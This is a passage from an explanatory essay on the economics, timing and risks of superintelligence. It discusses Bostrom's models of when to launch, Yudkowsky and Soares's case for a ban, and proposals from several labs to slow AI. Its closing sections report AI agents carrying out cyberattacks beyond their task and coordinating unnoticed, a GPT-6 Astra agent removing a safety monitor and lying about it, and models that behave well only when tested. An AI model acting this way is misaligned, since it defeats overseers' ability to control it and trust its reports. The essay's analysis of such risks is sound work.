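Food, clothes, medicines and electricity are scarce because producing them takes work and materials, so machines that do the work could make them nearly free. Growth matters most for goods like these, because billions of people still lack the basics. If output per person in sub-Saharan Africa grew by 30% a year from Amodei's figure of $2,000, it would reach the US level of $75,000 in about 14 years. At 2.5% a year, it would take almost 150 years.

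Land is different because nobody can make more of it where people want to live. Robots could build a house cheaply on an empty plain, but not on a particular beach. If everyone's income rises tenfold, bids for houses on that beach will probably rise about tenfold too, and the same people will end up living there. Abundance could still help indirectly, because people who don't have to live near a job can move to where land is cheap.

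Positional goods can't be plentiful, because their value depends on other people not having them. For example, only a tenth of the population can be in the richest tenth. Musk's superintelligence could give everyone a castle, but owning one would then no longer confer status. As other things become cheap, people may spend more of their income competing for status. This is one reason Eurasia Review's *Humans Would Have To Adapt To A World Of Abundance* expects money to stay important. The article considers an end to scarcity in basic goods plausible, but doubts that people who compare themselves with their neighbours would ever feel they had enough.

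People also value some work because a person does it. Computers have played better chess than people for decades, but audiences still pay to watch human champions. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that 5% to 10% of today's tasks are like this, and that some people may value human teachers and therapists for the same reason. On their assumptions, output could still grow more than a thousandfold.

None of this rules out post-scarcity, which concerns only the things people need, not status. Housing and care are harder to make abundant, because housing depends partly on land, and looking after children, the sick and the old still depends on human time. Cheap factory goods alone wouldn't let most people stop working, because they would still have to pay for rent and care.

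### Who would own the machines

Most people now get their share of output by working. In Jones and Tonetti's model, they can keep doing so only if automation stays incomplete. If 3% of tasks always need people, wages eventually absorb nearly all income, because human work is the only scarce input left. But if machines can do every task, capital's share of income rises to 100% and the share from wages falls to zero. Complete automation also makes growth explode in the model, so the most abundant future is the one where people can least rely on wages for a share of output.

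People who own shares in the machines would do well in that future, and others would depend on the owners or the government. The usual proposal is a universal basic income. Paying $12,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $4.1 trillion, or 16% of the country's output using Amodei's figure for output per person. Capital's share of income in American business was about 42% in 2023, so funding the payments with a tax on capital income alone would require a rate well over one third. The net cost would be lower if the payments replaced some existing benefits.

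Altman made a more specific proposal in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value, in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land. The money and shares would go into a fund for all adult citizens. He estimated that if company and land values doubled over a decade, each of 250 million adults would then receive about $13,500 a year ($3.4 trillion in total). People would own part of the companies that benefit from AI, so their income would grow along with profits, but the payments would still replace only a fraction of a typical wage.

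Eurasia Review reports that some observers expect much larger payments, starting at tens of thousands of dollars a year and, in the richest scenarios, approaching $1 million per person by 2040. To equal that sum, American output per person would have to grow about 13-fold, or roughly 20% a year from now until 2040, and nothing would be left for investment or public services. That rate is about twice what Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation reaches in 2040.

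A modest payment of $12,000 a person would become easy to afford if output grew tenfold, since it would take 1.6% of output instead of 16%. The payments would be hardest to fund in the years after AI had replaced many workers but before output had grown much. Governments would then have to raise large sums from companies that still needed money to build chip factories and power stations, and a heavy tax might delay the growth meant to make the payments affordable.

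A national scheme also leaves out people in other countries. If a few countries own most of the machines, a tax that funds payments to every American gives nothing to someone in Nigeria, whose country may have lost the export industries it needed to grow richer. Doubling average income for the roughly 1.3 billion people of sub-Saharan Africa would cost about $2.6 trillion a year at Amodei's figure, or a tenth of American output. Rich countries together could already pay for much of that, but they have not chosen to.

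## Whether the goal is worth pursuing, and how fast

Even if superintelligence could do everything its advocates promise, people would still have to decide how much risk to accept for it and who may accept that risk on everyone else's behalf, and forecasts can't settle either question.

### What a year of delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would eventually prevent most of these deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions more deaths. Slow drug trials wouldn't change this, because if cures arrive ten years after superintelligence, building it a year later would delay the cures by a year. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

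Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about the technology, has made the most detailed case against long delays. Critics say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom (2026) replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too, from age or disease. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

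In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. Superintelligence either kills everyone at once, with probability x, or lets medicine hold each person's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. A constant risk that low gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

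The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the size of the prize. Bostrom's formulas give very different answers when one assumption changes and the others stay the same:

| Change in the assumptions | Highest risk of death worth accepting |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before (Bostrom's typical value) | 93% |
| Superintelligence has only a 10% chance of ending ageing, and otherwise lifespans stay the same | 77% |
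| People value each year 3% less than the year before it | 44% |
| Success adds 20 years of life instead of 1,360 | 33% |
| Superintelligence has only a 1% chance of ending ageing | 25% |

The 3% discount rate makes a year of life a century from now worth only about 5% of a year today, so most of the 1,400 years hardly count.

The 77% figure is a good reason to distrust the method. Someone who accepted that gamble would have a 77% chance of dying at once, a 21% chance of an ordinary lifespan and a 2% chance of living for many centuries. Hardly anyone would agree to it. Bostrom himself remarks that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately.

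### How long to wait

People can also launch superintelligence later, after more work on safety. Bostrom works out the best delay by assuming that this work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk every year. The delay that gives people now alive the most expected years of life is:

wait = (1/r) × ln(p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

Here p is the risk of launching today, m₀ is the yearly risk of dying before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), and m₁ is the yearly risk afterwards (1/1,400). The rate of safety progress, r, is 0.105 if researchers remove 10% of the remaining risk each year. If the formula gives a negative number, launching at once is best.

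| Risk if launched today | Safety work removes 2% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

When safety work is progressing quickly, a short wait makes sense because the work is soon done, but when progress is very slow, it is often better to launch superintelligence immediately because waiting achieves little. Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high.

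Under the same formula, if researchers remove 10% of the remaining risk each year, waiting stops being worthwhile and the launch should go ahead once the chance of killing everyone has fallen to 19%. Another year would lower that chance by about two percentage points, but the expected number of lives saved would roughly equal the number of people who would die that year and would otherwise have benefited.

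The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant yearly risk of 2.5% implies that about 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion people will die next year, more than three times the real number. The actual death rate is about 0.75%, because most people are young and will die decades from now. At that rate, the best delay under the formula lasts until the risk falls to about 6% instead of 19%. If the risk started at 50%, this would take about 20 years instead of nine. The best delay lies somewhere between the two, since death rates among today's population will rise as people age.

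For people now alive, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by roughly three quarters of a percentage point or more.

How much a delay would lower the risk depends on when it happens. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest after a company has finished the system but before the system is widely deployed, because researchers can then study it directly. He imagines very rapid gains for weeks or months, good progress for about a year, and then a slowdown. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause.

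This advice is hard to follow because a company can pause on its own only while it leads its rivals, and Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months. Companies that race to develop the technology are unlikely to have much time to pause once they have it. A pause imposed by governments could last longer, but he warns that it might become permanent, move the work into secret military projects, or let chips and methods accumulate until progress resumes with a dangerous jump.

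Häggström calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent". But Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and in a preface to an online version he stresses that it leaves out other important factors.

### Future people, and people who would refuse

The largest omission is everyone not yet born. About 130 million babies are born each year, so another thousand years at this rate would add 130 billion people. If their lives count as much as those of people now alive, a year's delay needs to lower the chance of extinction by only about 0.04 percentage points to be worthwhile. Bostrom similarly argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

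Some philosophers reply that nobody is harmed by never existing. But a person who accepts this can still care about more than their own remaining years. Many parents, for example, would refuse centuries of extra life if it put their children at serious risk.

The average also hides conflicts between people alive today. At American death rates, a person of 85 or over has about a 14% chance of dying during a year's delay, while a ten-year-old has only about a 0.01% chance. For the child, even a tiny improvement in safety justifies waiting another year. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from speed, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should move faster. He may be right, but nobody has asked these groups whether they want to move faster.

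The comparison with surgery also fails on consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but a company that launches a superintelligence exposes everyone to the risk, including people who would have refused.

Surveys suggest that many people would delay or forbid the development of superhuman AI. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that opposes a race to superintelligence, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The poll may overstate opposition, because the Institute wrote the questions and few people would object to proof of safety. But the Pew Research Center, which has no such position, found in the same year that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI,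 while 10% were more excited than concerned.

Longer life, one of the promised rewards, doesn't appeal to everyone either. When Pew asked Americans in 2013 about medical treatments that would let people live to at least 120, 56% said they would not want them and 38% said they would. Some may have pictured extra decades of frailty, which is not what the advocates offer. All three surveys also predate the AI advances and cyberattacks of 2026.

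### From planning the Singularity to calling for a ban

Yudkowsky, who once drew up a plan to reach the Singularity by 2010, is now a leading opponent of building superintelligence. In autobiographical posts from 2008, he recalled once believing that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and then do it. In the early 2000s he decided that a mind could be extremely intelligent and still want something terrible, so he began to study how to give AI good aims. He later lost hope that anyone would solve this problem in time.

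*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, begins with how developers make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern AI system behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into it, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a process produces drives that match the developers' wishes in training but not elsewhere. Evolution selected people for having descendants, for example, and one result was a taste for sugar, because sweet foods supplied energy. People now satisfy that taste with artificial sweeteners that supply almost none. In the same way, an AI trained to be helpful might develop a drive for something that resembled helpfulness only during training.

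A superintelligence with strange goals could harm people without hating them, by using the matter and energy they depend on for its own purposes. It would also have reason to stop them from interfering. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would certainly lose such a conflict. They also think developers would get only one chance, because methods tested on systems too weak to take over would have to work the first time on one strong enough to do so.

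They want governments to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing centres that support it and research into better AI algorithms. But Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest that a team of people genetically engineered for extreme intelligence could help the world do this safely. Yudkowsky has reversed his view on how soon to build superintelligence more completely than his view on whether to build it.

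The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a 2025 review that the book moves too easily from imperfect alignment to catastrophe. An AI could have somewhat wrong goals and still prefer cooperating with people to fighting them. Other critics think that even a hostile superintelligence might leave some people alive. Developers can also examine a system, retrain it and compare versions, which evolution could not do. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that none of this helps if the system learns to hide its aims.

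Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the risk from building AI depends on how carefully companies train and inspect their systems, and on whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and believes people can make the risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. He agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, but doesn't accept that care alone would make superintelligence safe.

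Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to expect that training will produce some unintended aims. Their conclusion that human extinction is almost certain is less convincing, because it requires every later step of the argument to hold. Four independent steps with an 80% chance each would have only a 41% chance of all holding. But the case for stopping doesn't need near-certainty, because even a 5% risk of extinction is far higher than governments tolerate from any other industry.

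### Proposals to slow down

Several groups want something between a race and an indefinite ban. The strictest proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. Scientists might never reach broad agreement, so the prohibition could last indefinitely.

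In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a milder letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research if necessary (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Amodei signed the letter, and the number of signatories soon passed 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

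They asked for government help because no company can stop alone without falling behind its rivals, even if all the companies would prefer to slow down together, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains.

Amodei went further in September, when he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. He warned that more powerful agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months.

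Amodei proposed that every leading company give independent evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

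His first concrete limit is much smaller. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that improves future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. Six waiting periods would add up to 84 days, and a one-year delay would take 26. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and a first small step, but it is much less than what he says is needed.

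OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed capping capability instead. In an essay of 22 November 2026, he argued for perplexity limits like those OpenAI's statement on human control suggested later that month. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's test was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when it reached about 0.76. Pachocki expects further major abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

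These numbers are easier to interpret as probabilities. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model gives the correct next piece of text a typical probability of about 37%. At 0.76 it is 47%, and at 0.69 it is 50%. This measure remains useful after models master a particular test.

But companies divide text into pieces of different sizes. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more pieces per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per piece. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 100 units. If one splits it into 130 pieces and the other into 160, their errors per piece are 0.77 and 0.63, so only the second appears to have crossed the limit. Measuring the error per character would fix this.

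A harder problem, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stay under the cap and still build a much more powerful model. Pachocki hasn't said what the first limit should be or when it should take effect. By 23 November, no other company had publicly agreed to a limit, according to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026).

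Pachocki also says the strongest reason to keep moving quickly is that people will need powerful, well-aligned AI to defend them against other AI, for example by protecting infrastructure from rogue agents (quoted in Willison, 2026). He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The argument works only if the defenders' own AI is under control.

### Those who reject a slowdown

Other opponents of a slowdown care more about who develops the technology first. In his essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal and said that "whoever wins AI wins", while China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

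That charge has some basis. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that China can't overtake the United States and its allies during a slowdown. From an American point of view, this makes slowing down safer, but it gives China little reason to cooperate. A global agreement would probably have to offer China more than second place in AI.

The politics may still change. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Democrats won sweeping victories in the November midterm elections and predicts that they will press for AI safety rules despite Trump's opposition.

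### Objections to the goal itself

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object to the goal as well as the speed. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Torres is a philosopher who used to belong to some of the movements they criticise. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, singularitarianism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements inherited eugenics' aim of producing superior beings and its assumptions about whose lives are worth more. Julian Huxley, for example, helped popularise the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society.

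The history is relevant to who defines an "improved" human being, but it doesn't show that curing disease or ending poverty is a bad aim. People in the movements also disagree strongly about what to do. For example, Yudkowsky wants to ban the technology that Kurzweil wants to merge with.

Gebru and Torres make a stronger argument from engineering, which is that engineers test a bridge or a medicine for a defined use, but nobody can list everything to test in a system meant to do any task. They would prefer systems built for specific purposes. AlphaFold shows that such systems can make important scientific contributions, although they may never produce the rapid progress that Amodei expects from AI that runs the research itself.

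In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025, the digital humanities scholar James O'Sullivan criticises advocates' claim that superintelligence is inevitable. He argues that people who believe this claim stop asking whether to build superintelligence and discuss only how to adapt, which suits the companies building it.

Events in 2026 partly support him, because OpenAI chose to pause training of its most capable models. Even Wang agrees that the path isn't inevitable. But one company's freedom to pause doesn't show that all companies and countries can coordinate. The risk that someone else will go ahead, as Vinge argues, remains a serious practical obstacle, though it depends on incentives that treaties and laws can change.

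Success might also bring problems. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do in a world where technology could do everything better. Losing paid work is only part of the problem, because many leisure activities also depend on being useful, and little might remain that anyone needed a particular person to do. A pill might keep people healthy more effectively than exercise, and a machine might teach children with more patience and skill than their parents.

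Bostrom replies that a good life doesn't depend entirely on being needed. People could still enjoy pleasure, beauty and friendship, and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals that they have to reach by their own efforts. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but having a machine put it there would defeat the purpose. Traditions and relationships can create such goals too. For example, someone who wants a friend to come to their wedding would not accept a robot instead.

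This resolves the worry for people who already find most of their meaning in such things. It is less comforting for doctors or scientists who live to solve problems that matter to others, because a self-chosen challenge doesn't replace saving someone's life. But preserving that work for doctors would require patients to stay ill, and few would agree to that.

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an immortal person would eventually run out of things that mattered to them, or would change so much that their future interests would give them no reason now to go on living. But the advocates promise to end only involuntary death, so anyone who grew tired of life could still end it. Williams's objection is therefore a better argument against compulsory immortality than against giving people the choice.

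### Whether people can achieve a goal they can't control

The companies trying to build superintelligence acknowledge that they can't yet show they would control it, which they would need to do for the goal to be achievable. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (reported in Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*). On the same day, OpenAI said its researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves (reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

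AI safety failures have already occurred. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, coordinated through message boards without anyone noticing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges 'extreme caution' with pace of AI*. In October, OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, The Vanguard USA reports. People discovered both incidents and could respond, but they might not have that opportunity with a system far more intelligent than they are.

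Safety tests could provide some of the missing evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a 5% risk or an 80% risk. If it passes two tests, there is about a 96% chance that its risk is 5%. The same tests can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, since two passes raise the chance that the risk is 10% only from 50% to about 56%.

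Even the 96% assumes that the AI behaves the same way in tests as in use. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when people are testing them. If a dangerous system always noticed and behaved well, it would pass every test. After two passes, the chance that the tested system was the safer one would then be just under 50%, and more tests of that kind would not raise it.

None of this proves that control is impossible. Researchers might learn to read a system's aims from its internal workings, or find a form of monitoring that works even when the system can detect it. Until they do, a company that managed to build a superintelligence would have no good basis for promising that the machine would cure disease or share wealth as intended.
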